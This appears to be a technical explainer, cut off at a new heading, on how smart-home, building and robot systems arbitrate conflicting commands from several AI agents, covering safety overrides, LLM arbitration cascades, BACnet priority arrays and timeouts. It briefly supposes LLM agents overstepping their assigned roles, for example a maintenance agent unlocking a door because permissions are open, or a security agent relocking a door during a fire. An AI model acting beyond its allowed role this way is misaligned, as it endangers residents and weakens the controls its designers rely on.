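# How conflicting commands from several AI agents to the same physical device are resolved: priorities, safety overrides, arbiters and fallbacks

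## What counts as a conflict between commands

Devices in homes, power grids and vehicles often take commands from more than one program. Commands conflict when the devices cannot carry them all out, or when their combined effect defeats the purpose of one of them. The *arbiter* is the rule, formula, language model or person that then decides between them. An *agent* is a program that reads sensor data and issues commands on its own. Many recent agents run on a large language model (LLM), a system trained on text that can work out a response to a situation described in words. An *actuator* is the part of a device that acts on the world, such as a lock, valve, motor or heater. A *setpoint* is the value that a command asks the device to reach or hold, such as 21 °C or 50% fan speed.

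Designers have practical reasons to divide the work among several agents, even though a single agent would avoid some of these conflicts. *HearthNet* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses LLM agents on separate machines to run a home. One agent runs on a phone because some appliances can be controlled only through a phone app, and because the phone has a camera and a light sensor that the home's central computer lacks. *S5-SHB Agent* (Rangila, Siriweera and colleagues, 2026) instead divides a smart home among seven agents, each with its own purpose: safety, health, security, privacy, energy, climate or maintenance. All seven read the same sensor data every 20 seconds and propose commands. This division lets the safety agent run on a more capable and more expensive model than the energy agent.

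Suppose a Safety agent detects smoke in a house at night and commands the front door to unlock so that people can get out, while a Security agent commands it to lock so that nobody can get in. In the same house, three agents send setpoints to one ventilation fan: Health sends 80%, Climate 50% and Energy 20%. The door has only two positions, so the system can carry out only one of the two commands. The fan can run at any speed, so the system could either choose one request or merge all three, for instance by averaging them.

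### Same device, different action

The simplest test for a conflict looks only at the device and the action. Rangila and colleagues flag two commands *c*₁ and *c*₂ when

device(*c*₁) = device(*c*₂) and action(*c*₁) ≠ action(*c*₂).

The door has one such pair and the fan has three. Zhan and colleagues use almost the same test, "same device, incompatible states", and "incompatible" is the better word because two actions can differ without conflicting. If one agent switches a lamp on while another sets its colour to warm white, the lamp can do both.

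This definition can flag too much, but a bigger problem is that it misses conflicts between commands to different devices. Suppose one agent turns on a heater because the room is cold, and another opens a motorised window in the same room to let in light or air. The definition doesn't count this as a conflict, even though the heat escapes through the window. *Cross-App Interference Threats in Smart Homes* (Chi, Zeng and colleagues, 2018), a study of automation apps for Samsung's SmartThings platform, calls this a goal conflict. The paper represents each automation rule as a trigger *T*, a condition *C* and an action *A*. In an actuator race, two rules share a trigger, their conditions can hold together, and their actions on one actuator are opposite (*A*₁ = ¬*A*₂). A goal conflict requires only overlapping circumstances and opposite goals, *G*(*A*₁) = ¬*G*(*A*₂), and the rules need not fire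 at the same moment. However, a command names its device and action but seldom its goal, so somebody has to write down, or a model has to guess, that an open window cools a room.

One agent's action can also trigger another's rule. Among apps in the public SmartThings repository, Chi and colleagues found three that can combine to unlock a door when a sensor detects motion. *CurlingIron* switches on electrical outlets when somebody moves. *SwitchChangesMode* changes the home's mode when a switch turns on. *MakeItSo* then restores that mode's lock positions. No two of these commands contradict each other, but nobody asked for the door to be unlocked, and a burglar who can fool the motion sensor can get in.

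Commands can also conflict without arriving in the same round. Suppose Energy sends 20% whenever the fan's power consumption passes a limit, and Climate sends 50% whenever the room becomes humid. The fan uses too much power at 50%, but humidity climbs when it runs at 20%. If the agents act every 20 seconds and the room responds that fast, the fan changes speed 180 times an hour, even though each round contains only one command for it and nothing to compare that command to. The SmartThings app *LightUptheNight* contained the same kind of loop with lamps. One rule turns the lights on below a certain brightness, say 30 lux, and another turns them off above 50 lux. If switching the lamps moves the reading across both limits, they keep flashing, which can damage the devices and trigger seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy.

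### Detecting conflicts

Comparing pending commands is the method that takes the least computation. The system built by Rangila and colleagues first checks the sender's registration, signature and permissions. A detector then compares each command that passes with the others still waiting. For *n* commands to one device, that means *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, which is very little work for any realistic *n*. The method needs no knowledge of the house and works on any agent, including an LLM whose next command nobody can predict. It detects the door and fan disputes but misses the heater, the chain of apps and the alternating commands.

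A system can catch some of the conflicts that a queue misses by also checking new commands against earlier requests. In a demonstration of HearthNet, a resident announced that they were working from home, and the agents adjusted the lights. Minutes later, a scheduled evening routine triggered a proposal to dim them to 20%. The earlier command had already run, so it would no longer have been in a queue for comparison. The root agent, which coordinates the others, found the conflict by looking up the resident's request in a shared log, and it left the lights alone. Zhan and colleagues report that it detected and resolved the conflict in all five trials. They tested one scenario in one home with about ten devices, but the idea of checking new commands against earlier requests does not depend on the size of the home.

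Detecting the conflict between the heater and the window also requires a description of how the house works physically. *SHACR* (Marghalani, Aljoby and Arslan, 2026) stores this description as a graph. Its nodes stand for rooms, devices, what each device can do, quantities such as temperature, and the triggers, conditions and actions of every rule. The most important type of edge, AFFECTS, can record facts that aren't in the text of any rule, for example that running a heater changes the room's temperature, or that switching off a smart plug cuts the power to the security camera on that plug.

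The path between two rules then determines the class of conflict. In a *logical* conflict, both actions assign different values to the same state, as with the front door, and the path needs no AFFECTS edge. A *semantic* conflict runs through the environment. For example, a heater raises the temperature until a rule opens the window, the room cools, and the heater starts again. A *physical* conflict follows a longer chain, through several kinds of node, and violates a stated safety condition. In the paper's example, a robot vacuum cleaner crosses the hallway and trips the motion sensor. This sets a flag meaning that somebody is home, which unlocks the front door of an empty apartment.

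To test the system, they took 203 rules from public repositories and platform documentation and placed them in 70 simulated apartments. By their labels, 88 of the rules were involved in conflicts, of which 38 were in logical conflicts, 31 in semantic and 19 in physical. A detector that uses only the narrow definition can therefore find at most 38 of the 88, or 43%. The team also rebuilt two earlier detectors, IoTC² and VISCR, from their published descriptions, and ran an LLM with and without the graph.

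| Detector | Conflicted rules found (of 88) | False alarms (of 115 clean rules) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VISCR, rule text only | 33 | 14 | 0.49 |
| IoTC², rule text only | 38 | 14 | 0.54 |
| LLM, rule text only | 42 | 14 | 0.59 |
| LLM with graph | 70 | 20 | 0.79 |
| LLM with graph and seven examples | 79 | 0 | 0.95 |

F1 combines precision (*P*), the share of flagged rules that conflict, and recall (*R*), the share of conflicting rules that the detector flags. The formula is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). For the LLM with the graph, precision is 70/90 = 0.78 and recall is 70/88 = 0.80, so F1 is 0.79.

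All three of its rows use the same LLM (Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025), so the rise from 42 to 70 comes from the graph. A model from late 2026 might well infer more from the rule text alone, but it still could not identify which plug powers the camera if nobody had written that down. The 0.95 is less trustworthy because four of the seven examples targeted false alarms the system had produced on this same testbed, and Marghalani and colleagues themselves call the perfect precision likely optimistic. Semantic conflicts were the hardest to detect, and the system found 16 of 31 without examples. In the paper's algorithm, the LLM reads the relevant part of the graph and identifies the conflicts, so the results can vary, although the paper describes detection as deterministic traversal of the graph. An earlier version did the comparison inside the database query and could find only logical conflicts.

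Some of the 14 false alarms that IoTC² and VISCR share are pairs of rules that can never apply together, such as one that turns a grow light on below 200 lux and another that turns it off above 800. A detector that reads rules in advance has to work out whether their conditions overlap, which is unnecessary when comparing live commands because both have already been issued. In other false alarms, a safety rule unlocks a door when there is smoke and a routine rule locks it when everybody is away, which is nearly the dispute in the example house. Marghalani and colleagues label these pairs clean because the safety rule is meant to win, but that label assumes an arbiter will enforce its priority. Without an arbiter, the lock receives two orders and can obey only one, so the pair is a conflict, even though most people would accept that the safety rule should win.

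Model checking is the most thorough of the methods because it searches everything the system could do. An engineer writes a model *M* of the house's possible states and the transitions between them, and a property *φ* that should hold. The checker tests whether *M* satisfies *φ*, written *M* ⊨ *φ*. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of verification methods, describes the standard procedure. The checker turns the opposite property, ¬*φ*, into an automaton, combines it with *M*, and looks for an endless run that both allow. Such a run is a counterexample, a specific sequence of states in which *φ* fails.

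For the flashing lamps, *φ* could be "the lights eventually stay on or stay off". The model has a dark state, in which one rule switches the lights on, and a bright state, in which the other switches them off. The checker finds the loop between the two states and prints it as a counterexample. A model checker can therefore easily detect this alternation, which a comparison of pending commands cannot detect. *A Survey on Conflict Detection in IoT-based Smart Homes* (2023) describes researchers using the checker SPIN in this way on home networks, with separate models of the environment, the appliances and the services, and notes that the counterexample makes the origin of a violation easy to identify.

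Checking every state can be slow, because thirty devices that can each be on or off already have 2³⁰ joint states, about a billion. *SAFECHAIN* (2019) avoided much of this work by removing redundant checks, and verified 300 automation rules in under a second where an unoptimised checker could need more than 15 minutes. It also used a simple model of the physical house rather than an accurate one, corrected the model from current readings, and repeated the check every second or whenever the state changed.

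LLM agents pose a difficulty that rules do not, because they can send commands that nobody wrote down beforehand. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* explains that some verification systems treat the model as a non-deterministic oracle, a component that might return any of its possible outputs. This covers every command the agent could send, but it can also yield counterexamples that the real agent might never produce.

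### What happens with no arbiter

If nothing decides between the commands, the lock carries out each one as it arrives. Suppose Safety and Security send their commands at the same instant, and "unlock" takes 40 milliseconds to cross the network while "lock" takes 90. The door unlocks for 50 milliseconds and then stays locked. If the delays were swapped, it would stay unlocked. A device that accepts the first command and ignores the rest would reverse both results, which is just as arbitrary. With LLM agents, inference usually adds more delay than the network does. Zhan and colleagues measured one to five seconds of inference at each step. When the last command wins, the slower model's command therefore tends to prevail, even though it may be out of date by the time it arrives.

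Chi and colleagues tested two apps that sent opposite commands to one window opener. In some runs the opener's switch only turned on, in some it only turned off, and in others it did both, in either order.

Commands that cover several devices can leave them in a state that no agent requested. In *Home, SafeHome*, Ahsan, Yang and colleagues (2020) ran two routines on real smart-home devices, one that turned all the lights on and another, started a little later, that turned them all off. When the two started close together, some runs left some lights on and others off. The paper also describes a worse conflict, in which a bedtime routine closes the garage door while a robotic rubbish bin is on its way out.

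Their remedy guarantees a final state that the routines could have produced by running one at a time, in some order. The most permissive version of this guarantee made routines at most about 23% slower than running commands as they arrived. The guarantee prevents the half-lit house, but it doesn't determine whether the front door ends up locked, because "unlock, then lock" and "lock, then unlock" are both valid orders.

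*Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of arrival order. In a simulated grid world, six agents each propose to move or stay put based on the same frozen picture of the world, so arrival order cannot affect what they propose. The researchers fed the six proposals to the program in all 720 possible orders for each of eight situations. When the program carried out proposals one by one, six agents contending for space ended up in one of four arrangements, and six agents moving in a line ended up in one of six, depending only on the order. When the program collected all the proposals before deciding, and settled contests by a ranking that did not depend on arrival, each situation had exactly one outcome.

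Refusing every contested move also produces a single outcome, but it works poorly. With six agents and one doorway, only 31.25% of the agents reached their goals within 24 steps under refusal. With random tickets, which the program draws before it checks the order of arrival, 90.28% did, and with a fixed ranking, 91.67%. In a task where four agents had to visit the same central cell and return, none returned in time under refusal, while all four did under every other method.

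Carrying out proposals one by one did nearly as well in the doorway, at 89.58%, and none of the methods ever produced an illegal position. Dependence on arrival order is therefore dangerous only when some possible outcomes do more harm than others. This evidence comes from scripted agents. Chen and colleagues also re-examined the 971 usable steps of older LLM runs, but no two agents made valid moves for the same cell, so those runs could not show how the methods compare when LLM agents compete.

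For the front door, refusal would mean ignoring both commands and leaving the bolt where it was, so the door would usually stay locked during a fire at night.

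## A four-layer scheme followed step by step

S5-SHB Agent, the smart-home system that Rangila and colleagues published in March 2026, resolves conflicts with a *cascade* of four methods, moving to the next method only if the current one gives no answer. The first is a safety override, under which any command from the Safety agent wins outright. The second is arbitration by an LLM, the third is a score computed from each agent's record, and the fourth is a fixed ranking of the agents.

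### The agents and their cycle

Besides its seven household agents, the system has three that work across all areas of the home. The natural language understanding (NLU) agent turns residents' spoken or typed requests into commands. The Anomaly agent uses statistical and machine-learning models instead of an LLM to look for unusual sensor readings. The Arbitration agent settles conflicts. Each of the ten agents has a priority between 0 and 1.

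| Agent | Priority | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1.0 | Responds to fire, smoke and gas |
| Arbitration | 0.95 | Settles conflicts |
| Health | 0.9 | Monitors residents' wellbeing |
| Anomaly | 0.88 | Detects unusual readings |
| NLU | 0.85 | Interprets residents' requests |
| Security | 0.8 | Detects intruders, operates locks and alarms |
| Privacy | 0.7 | Manages cameras |
| Energy | 0.6 | Schedules power use |
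| Climate | 0.5 | Controls temperature and humidity |
| Maintenance | 0.4 | Monitors the condition of devices |

These are the default values, and residents can shift four of them with two sliders.

The system collects sensor readings every 10 seconds. In each 20-second cycle, the seven household agents call an LLM in parallel. Each prompt combines a description of the agent's role, the readings and the residents' preferences. The LLM returns a command and a confidence between 0 and 1. The agent signs the command with a private key and submits it to a blockchain, a log in which every block of entries contains a hash of the previous block, so anyone can detect later tampering. The conflict detector then compares the waiting commands.

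The signature matters here because the safety override depends entirely on who sent a command. It stops the Energy agent, for instance, from passing off a command as the Safety agent's, but it can't show that the Safety agent was right.

The permission check does much less, because every agent may command every device. Rangila and colleagues chose this so that a missing permission could never block a response to danger. Only the prompts keep the agents to their roles. The Safety agent's prompt directs it to smoke sensors, gas detectors, locks, lights and thermostats, and the Privacy agent's to cameras and lights. An LLM will usually follow such instructions, but if the Maintenance agent misreads its role and tries to unlock the front door, the permission check will let it. The need to respond to danger is a reason to give the Safety agent access to every device, but it hardly applies to the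 Maintenance agent. Zhan and colleagues took the opposite approach in HearthNet, where the agents that manage devices have no standing permission to operate any of them. The root agent has to approve each change with a *lease*, a short-lived permission for one agent to do one kind of thing within stated limits, so an agent that can't get a lease for the lock can't start a conflict over it.

### The front door

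In the example house, the Safety agent sends "unlock" and the Security agent sends "lock". The detector flags the pair, and the override checks whether either command came from the agent registered as *safety-agent-001*. The "unlock" command did, so the door unlocks and the other three methods don't run.

The override depends on which agent sent the command, not on the command itself or the smoke reading. If Safety had sent "lock" and Security "unlock", the door would have locked. Safety also wins when nobody is in danger, for example if it asks the thermostat for 20 °C and Health asks for 23 °C.

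Most of the delay comes from the 20-second cycle. If smoke appears just after a cycle has begun, the Safety agent detects it almost 20 seconds later, and its LLM call then takes a median of 743 milliseconds. Its command may also have to wait for the other agents. The system launches the calls with the Python function *asyncio.gather*, which returns only when all of them have finished, and the Maintenance agent's median was 4,131 milliseconds. If the system compares commands only at that point, the door unlocks about 24 seconds after the smoke appears.

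Writing the command into the blockchain takes very little time by comparison. For their recommended configuration in an emergency, Rangila and colleagues give 15.2 milliseconds in a table and 6.8 in the text, while the abstract gives less than 10. The 8.4-millisecond difference between the table and the text is about 0.04% of a cycle.

Those figures also depend on the emergency producing many entries. Adding a block requires a trial-and-error search for a number that gives the block a suitable hash, and the system makes this search easier when recent blocks contain many entries. In the test, emergency blocks held 10 to 15 entries each, and the difficulty took two blocks to reach its minimum. The system has no separate signal for danger, so a single "unlock" command after a quiet night would be added at the higher difficulty built up overnight.

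### The Safety agent and the Emergency Scanner

Twenty seconds is a long time in a gas leak, so the system has a second safety mechanism, the Emergency Scanner, that doesn't wait for the agents. It is part of the software layer that operates the devices, and it compares readings with fixed thresholds: 0.3 for smoke (no unit given), 50 parts per million for carbon monoxide, 5,000 for carbon dioxide and 1,000 for natural gas. When a reading reaches its threshold, the scanner triggers the emergency response immediately, without an LLM or the blockchain. Separate rules in the same layer correct the temperature when it rises above 30 °C or falls below 16 °C. The scanner and these rules keep working if every LLM provider is down.

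The system therefore has two different safety mechanisms. The Safety agent is a language model whose commands win conflicts because they come from that agent. It can respond to combinations of readings that no threshold covers, such as smoke at 0.2 and a kitchen that is heating up fast, but it can also misjudge them. The scanner acts before the agents propose anything, so it never enters a conflict. It is fast and predictable, but it doesn't respond to smoke at 0.29 because that is below its threshold.

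The override also does not protect the scanner's changes. Suppose smoke reaches 0.3 and the scanner's response includes unlocking the front door. In the next cycle, the Safety agent sends no command for the door because it is already unlocked. The Security agent sends "lock" because the door is unlocked at night. With only one command for the door waiting, the detector finds no conflict and the override has no Safety command to favour, so the door locks during a fire. The scanner would presumably unlock it at its next reading, and Security might lock it again 20 seconds later. Preventing this requires a rule that keeps the scanner's changes in place until the smoke clears, which neither the conflict detector nor the override provides.

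### The fan

Health commands the fan to run at 80%, Climate at 50% and Energy at 20%. None of these commands comes from Safety, so the override passes them to the Arbitration agent.

The Arbitration agent gives an LLM the conflicting commands, the current readings, the residents' preferences, and the agents' priorities and past scores. The LLM then selects one of the commands rather than setting a compromise speed. If the carbon dioxide reading is high and the residents have said they prefer comfort to savings, it would probably pick 80%. If the air is fine and the residents have set quiet hours, 20% is the more sensible choice. The other layers can't make this distinction because they don't use the readings.

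Rangila and colleagues define LLM arbitration for two commands at a time, so the fan's three commands would need two or three calls, and the answers might be inconsistent. The model might choose 80% over 50%, 50% over 20%, and then 20% over 80%. The fan would then have no winning command, but the case wouldn't move to the next layer because every call had succeeded. Presenting all three commands in one prompt would avoid the problem. Scores and rankings can't produce such a cycle, because they give each agent a single number.

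The record score is used if LLM arbitration "fails", which presumably means that the call returned no usable answer, for example because it timed out or the reply was garbled. The score is based 60% on an agent's record of accepted commands and conflicts and 40% on its priority. If the three agents have equal records, Health wins and the fan runs at 80%. Energy could win if its record were sufficiently better, and the fan would then run at 20%.

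If the system can't compute scores either, it uses the fixed ranking. Health has priority 0.9, Energy 0.6 and Climate 0.5, so the fan runs at 80%. This layer produces an answer as long as no two competing agents have the same priority.

Each step down the cascade uses less information. The LLM uses the present situation, the score depends only on the past and the priorities, and the ranking depends only on the priorities. The fan could therefore run at 20% during quiet hours while the arbiter is working, then jump to 80% when one call times out, even though nothing in the house has changed.

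Rangila and colleagues present the ranking as a guarantee that the system resolves conflicts even if all LLMs and the scoring fail. That is true, but a complete LLM outage would leave few conflicts to resolve. The seven household agents and the NLU agent depend on LLMs, so only the Anomaly agent would still send new commands, and no other agent would send new ones that conflict with them. The last two layers are useful mainly when the arbiter's call fails and the other agents' calls succeed. This could happen if a single call fails by chance, or because the arbiter uses a different provider, which the system allows.

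### When a cascade should move on

Software engineers used cascades long before LLMs. *A Survey of Linguistic Structures for Application-level Fault-Tolerance* (2015) describes the *recovery block*, which Randell proposed in 1975 to protect against design faults. A programmer supplies several versions of the same routine and an acceptance test. The system saves its state, runs the primary version and applies the test to the result. If the result fails, the system restores the saved state and tries the next version, until one passes or all have failed. According to *A Fault-tolerance Linguistic Structure for Distributed Applications* (2016), an exception (an error that interrupts a version) also counts as a failed test.

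The smart-home cascade has an equivalent of the exception but not of the test. If LLM arbitration gives no answer, S5-SHB Agent has two more methods to fall back on, but nothing checks whether an answer it does give is a good one. A bad answer therefore ends the case, and the later layers can't correct it. Randell held that fault tolerance needs redundancy both for detecting errors and for recovering from them, and S5-SHB Agent provides it only for recovery.

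A simple acceptance test for the fan might reject any speed below 50% while carbon dioxide is above 1,000 parts per million, and pass the case to the record score instead. The test would have to run before the command reached the fan, because the physical effects of a command, such as stale air or a door left open, can't be rolled back the way a program's memory can. It would also be only as good as its rule. *A Fault-tolerance Linguistic Structure for Distributed Applications* mentions cases in which recovery blocks alone covered more than 70% of failures, but many still got through.

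### The tests

Rangila and colleagues tested the agents in a simulated house with four rooms and 16 devices, and all the software ran on one workstation. The simulated data come from a related project, *S5-HES Agent* (Siriweera, Rangila and colleagues, 2026), which describes a simulator in which residents move at random between 16 activities, such as sleeping and cooking, with probabilities that depend on the time of day. Their activities determine which devices produce readings. Compared with two sets of recordings from real homes, the simulated messages contained every expected field, but the ranges of the values overlapped by only 67% to 76%. Because the scanner works by thresholds, we can't tell from these tests how often real readings would set it off.

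The first experiment used four of Google's Gemini models. Each model ran two 30-cycle sessions, one without faults and one with seven faults: smoke, a gas leak, an intrusion, a temperature spike, motion, a power surge and a cascading emergency. The system accepted 99–100% of the agents' decisions with every model. With faults, Safety decisions rose from 27 to 50 and Maintenance decisions from 131 to 279, while Health decisions stayed at 17 and Security decisions rose only slightly, from 221 to 228.

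Rangila and colleagues interpret this pattern as a correct escalation. It does suggest that the agents noticed the faults, but the Safety agent also made 27 decisions in the four sessions without injected faults. Any of those decisions that conflicted with another agent's command would have won unconditionally. Oddly, the Security agent hardly reacted to an intrusion, although a single intrusion per session may have too little effect to show up in the total.

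The second experiment repeated the whole procedure ten times with one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. Five sessions included the seven faults and five did not. The agents made 3,916 decisions, and the system accepted every one. The call times of 743 to 4,131 milliseconds come from these sessions. The Health and Safety agents were the fastest, Maintenance was the slowest, and the other agents took between one and two seconds.

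These times may not apply to the system as designed. Its rules forbid running Safety or Health on a model from the cheaper "flash" class, but all ten sessions used Gemini 2.0 Flash. A more capable model may well be slower. Gemini 2.0 Flash is also old. Google Cloud's *model versions* page lists its release in February 2025 and its retirement on June 1, 2026. Current models would probably make better decisions, so the tests are weak evidence of how well or badly such agents would behave now.

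### What "accepted" can mean

If Safety and Security give the door conflicting commands, the system carries out one and discards the other, so an acceptance rate of 100% needs explaining.

The agents may never have come into conflict, though this seems unlikely because they made about 13 decisions per cycle for 16 devices, and every agent could command every device. If they never did, the sessions didn't test the cascade at all. Alternatively, "accepted" may mean that a decision had a valid signature and entered the blockchain, whether or not the device obeyed it. The figure would then show that the logging works. In either case, it doesn't measure how well the system resolves conflicts.

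The figure is also a problem for the record score, which rewards agents for accepted commands. If the system accepts every command, all agents have the same acceptance rate, and their records can differ only in conflict rate.

According to the abstract, arbitration resolves all conflicts between agents and consistently preserves safety decisions. The tables and figures don't show how many conflicts occurred, how they broke down by layer or whether the right command won. In the paper's comparison with five other systems, S5-SHB Agent gets the top rating for conflict resolution. But the criterion for that rating is having a cascade with several levels, so the rating would be the same even if the cascade always chose the wrong command. Zhan and colleagues ran a much smaller test, with five trials, but they counted the conflicts and reported what happened to them.

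The missing counts should be easy to produce, since the system logs every conflict along with the layer that resolved it, the winner and the reason. Finding out whether the right command won is harder, because each fault in the tests disappeared by itself after two cycles, or 40 seconds at the normal pace, whatever the agents did. Smoke, for example, cleared whether the door was locked or unlocked. The simulator's labels distinguish attacks from normal traffic, so a person would have to label the correct position of a lock.

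Rangila and colleagues acknowledge that they used simulated devices, one LLM provider and a fixed schedule of faults, and they plan to test the cascade harder with adversarial faults. The simulator would also suit a more direct test, because the same random seed reproduces the same house and events. A researcher could write down the right command for each conflict in advance, replay the same night with one layer switched off at a time, and count how often the cascade selects the right command.

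## Fixed priority orders

Under a fixed priority order, a designer ranks the command sources in advance, and the device obeys the highest-ranked source that has a command for it. If *S* is the set of sources with a command for the device and *π*(*a*) is the rank of source *a*, then

winner = arg max *π*(*a*) over all *a* in *S*.

The formula uses neither the command nor the state of the house, so on the example house's fan, Health (0.9) beats Energy (0.6) and Climate (0.5) whatever speeds they request.

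Because the rule uses so little information, it is fast and easy to check. A cheap chip inside the fan can compare a few numbers in microseconds, while an LLM may need seconds. The rule needs no model and no internet connection. The same set of sources always produces the same winner, so an engineer can test every case before installation. With ten agents, one list of ten ranks covers all 45 pairs. A resident who wonders why the fan is running at 80% can find the answer in the list.

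Designers still use priority orders around recent AI agents. *OperAItor* (2026), a framework in which AI agents help to operate simulated chemical plants, passes each command through a series of stages:

command to the plant = *F*(*S*(*A*(*u*, *a*), *q*), *f*).

Here *u* is the ordinary controller's command. Stage *A* applies an agent's permitted request *a*. Stage *S* applies any active interlocks *q*, which are automatic mechanisms that force equipment into a protective position. Stage *F* applies the equipment's faults *f*, such as a valve that no longer opens fully. Interlocks outrank agents without any comparison of priority numbers, because stage *S* comes after stage *A* and can replace what the agents requested.

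Priority orders can rank commands by their source, purpose or effect. S5-SHB Agent ranks them by source, so Health's command has a priority of 0.9 whether a bedroom is slightly stuffy or a resident has stopped breathing. Ranking by purpose or effect lets one program send urgent and routine commands at different priorities.

Fixed priority orders also differ in how long the winner keeps control of the device. S5-SHB Agent compares only the commands waiting at that moment, so a later command can override the winner even if it ranks lower. This is why the Security agent could lock the door 20 seconds after the Emergency Scanner had unlocked it. With a standing claim, the winner keeps control until it releases the device, and lower-ranked commands have to wait.

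### The BACnet priority array

In BACnet, a communication standard for building automation, each controllable output, such as a fan's speed, has a table of 16 slots called the *priority array*. Every command carries a priority from 1 (highest) to 16 (lowest), and the device keeps the commanded value in the slot with that number. Empty slots contain the value Null. The device continuously sets the output to the value in the filled slot with the highest priority. ASHRAE (2025), the engineering society that maintains the standard, quotes these rules in an official interpretation.

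A source gives up its claim by writing Null to its slot, and the next filled slot takes over. Writing 0 would not release the slot, because 0% is a command to stop the fan. A command without a priority number goes into slot 16. According to the OPC Foundation's *Command Prioritization*, if all the slots are empty, the output takes a preset value called Relinquish_Default.

The standard reserves some slots for particular purposes and lets each site assign the rest. The University of Minnesota's standard for its own buildings, *Division 25 Integrated Controls* (2024), assigns them as follows.

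| Slot | Use |
|---|---|
| 1 | Manual life safety |
| 2 | Automatic life safety |
| 5 | Critical equipment control |
| 6 | Minimum on/off |
| 8 | Manual operator override |
| 15 | Time schedule |
| 16 | Operator command |
| 3, 4, 7, 9–14 | Available |

Slot 6 protects equipment from rapid switching. After a compressor stops, for instance, the device can hold "off" in slot 6 for five minutes, and no command in slots 7 to 16 can restart the compressor sooner. A similar delay would slow the loop that made the lamps flash.

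The university chose how to use slots 15 and 16, and manufacturers also assign the available slots differently. Johnson Controls' *Command Priority Levels* (2022) assigns slot 7 to a heavy equipment delay, while Beckhoff's *Priority controller* assigns it to commands from an operator at the control cabinet. In a building with both makes of controller, an agent that writes to slot 7 on every device would overwrite a delay on one device and a person's command on another.

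The seven household agents would fit into the university's scheme. Suppose an engineer gives Safety slot 2 and the others slots 9 to 14, in order of their default priorities. Health then has slot 9, Energy slot 12 and Climate slot 13. The fan's Relinquish_Default is 30%, and no other slot contains a command.

| Time | Event | Slot 9 (Health) | Slot 12 (Energy) | Slot 13 (Climate) | Fan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
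| 18:00 | Energy writes 20% | Null | 20% | Null | 20% |
| 18:05 | Climate writes 50% | Null | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| 18:10 | Health writes 80% | 80% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| 19:00 | Climate writes 40% | 80% | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| 20:00 | Health writes Null | Null | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| 21:00 | Energy writes Null | Null | Null | 40% | 40% |
| 22:00 | Climate writes Null | Null | Null | Null | 30% |

Climate's first two writes succeed, but the fan doesn't respond to either. *Security and Human-Centered Assessment of BACnet-Controlled DALI Infrastructure* (Verush, 2026) describes the same situation on a test rack in Switzerland. Verush wrote the value 50 at priority 8 to a lighting output that a priority-2 command was holding at 100. The software replied that it had updated the property, but the priority-2 command still controlled the light. An LLM agent should read the output's actual value after every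 write, because if it took such a reply as proof, it would go on to reason from the wrong fan speed.

At 20:00 the fan returns to a speed that Energy requested two hours earlier, perhaps because electricity was expensive then. BACnet has optional properties that help detect such old commands. In a correction to the standard, ASHRAE (2020) defines Command_Time_Array, which records when each slot last received a command. The simpler property Last_Command_Time would mislead an agent here, because after Health's release it shows 20:00 instead of the time of Energy's command.

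### Forgotten overrides

If a technician who is repairing a duct writes 100% to slot 8 and forgets to clear it, Health, Energy and Climate can go on sending commands for months without changing the fan's speed. Their writes still succeed, so they receive no error. Only slots 1 to 7 can override the technician's command, so Safety could still stop the fan. The first sign of trouble may be the electricity bill, because a fan's power rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so it uses about eight times as much at 100% as at 50%.

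Balaji, Weibel and Agarwal (2016), in *Managing Commercial HVAC Systems*, interviewed ten people who ran or advised on heating and ventilation systems in large buildings, and forgotten overrides were one of seven recurring problems. An energy consultant called them "extremely common" and said that operators meant them to be temporary but were too busy to return and fix the underlying fault, so an override could stay "for weeks or years". Some operators had set a switch on the motor drive by hand, which a priority array might not show. The building software kept only a limited history of operators' actions and had no field for recording why an override was made.

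Ten interviews are too few to establish how often this happens, but it can happen wherever a standing claim has no end date, because the claim stays in force until somebody remembers to remove it.

One remedy is to let overrides expire. Fowler (2014), writing for an engineering consultancy, proposes a button that gives an operator manual control for a set period, such as 24 hours. This works well for a room that needs extra cooling during an event. It would be dangerous for the technician in the duct if the software override were the only thing keeping the fan off, because the fan could restart when the override expired. Fowler also suggests alerts for equipment no longer in automatic mode, which would suit that case better.

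BACnet can supply the data for such alerts. A device can store the time of each command and also its source, in a property called Value_Source that ASHRAE describes in another interpretation. A short program could list every slot-8 command older than a day, along with the person or program that issued it. An agent could run this check before concluding that the fan is broken.

### Layers and timeouts in robots

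A moving robot may need to switch between sources of control several times a minute, so it can't wait for somebody to clear a slot. *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (1986), by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, introduced the *subsumption architecture*, in which several layers of control run at the same time. The lowest layer avoids contact with objects, the next makes the robot wander, and the one above makes it explore. Brooks lists further layers for building maps, noticing changes and carrying out plans.

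A higher layer takes control through *suppression*, replacing a lower layer's output with its own. The lower layer keeps running, so when suppression ends, the robot acts on an output computed from current sensor readings, whereas a BACnet slot may contain a value from two hours ago.

Avoiding obstacles is at the bottom of the order, so the robot might drive into a wall if the exploring layer could suppress everything below it. The designer prevents this by choosing which signals each layer can replace. The exploring layer might replace the direction of travel, for example, but have no connection to the signal that stops the motors near an obstacle. This is more precise than ranking whole agents but harder to audit, because an engineer has to trace the connections to find out which layer takes precedence instead of reading a single list.

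ROS, a widely used collection of open-source robot software, includes a much simpler arbiter called *twist_mux*, which receives velocity commands from several inputs and passes on those from one. According to the ROS documentation, it chooses by priority, but each input also has a timeout, and separate lock signals can block inputs, for instance during an emergency stop. The example settings for a related package, *twist_mux_controller*, give manual control priority 100, autonomous driving 10 and an input named "unknown" 1, each with a timeout of 0.2 seconds.

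When a person moves the joystick, the manual commands override those from the autonomous system. If the manual commands stop for 0.2 seconds, the autonomous system regains control automatically, so the person doesn't have to hand it back.

Timeouts can fail in two ways. Some joystick programs keep sending "speed zero" when nobody is touching the stick, so the manual input never expires and the robot stands still even when the autonomous system sends commands. A sender can also be too slow for its timeout. If manual commands arrive three times a second and each is valid for 0.2 seconds of the 0.33-second gap, the autonomous system drives the robot for the remaining 40% of the time. With the same timeout, the household agents, which act every 20 seconds, would lose their claims almost immediately.

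### Ranking the command

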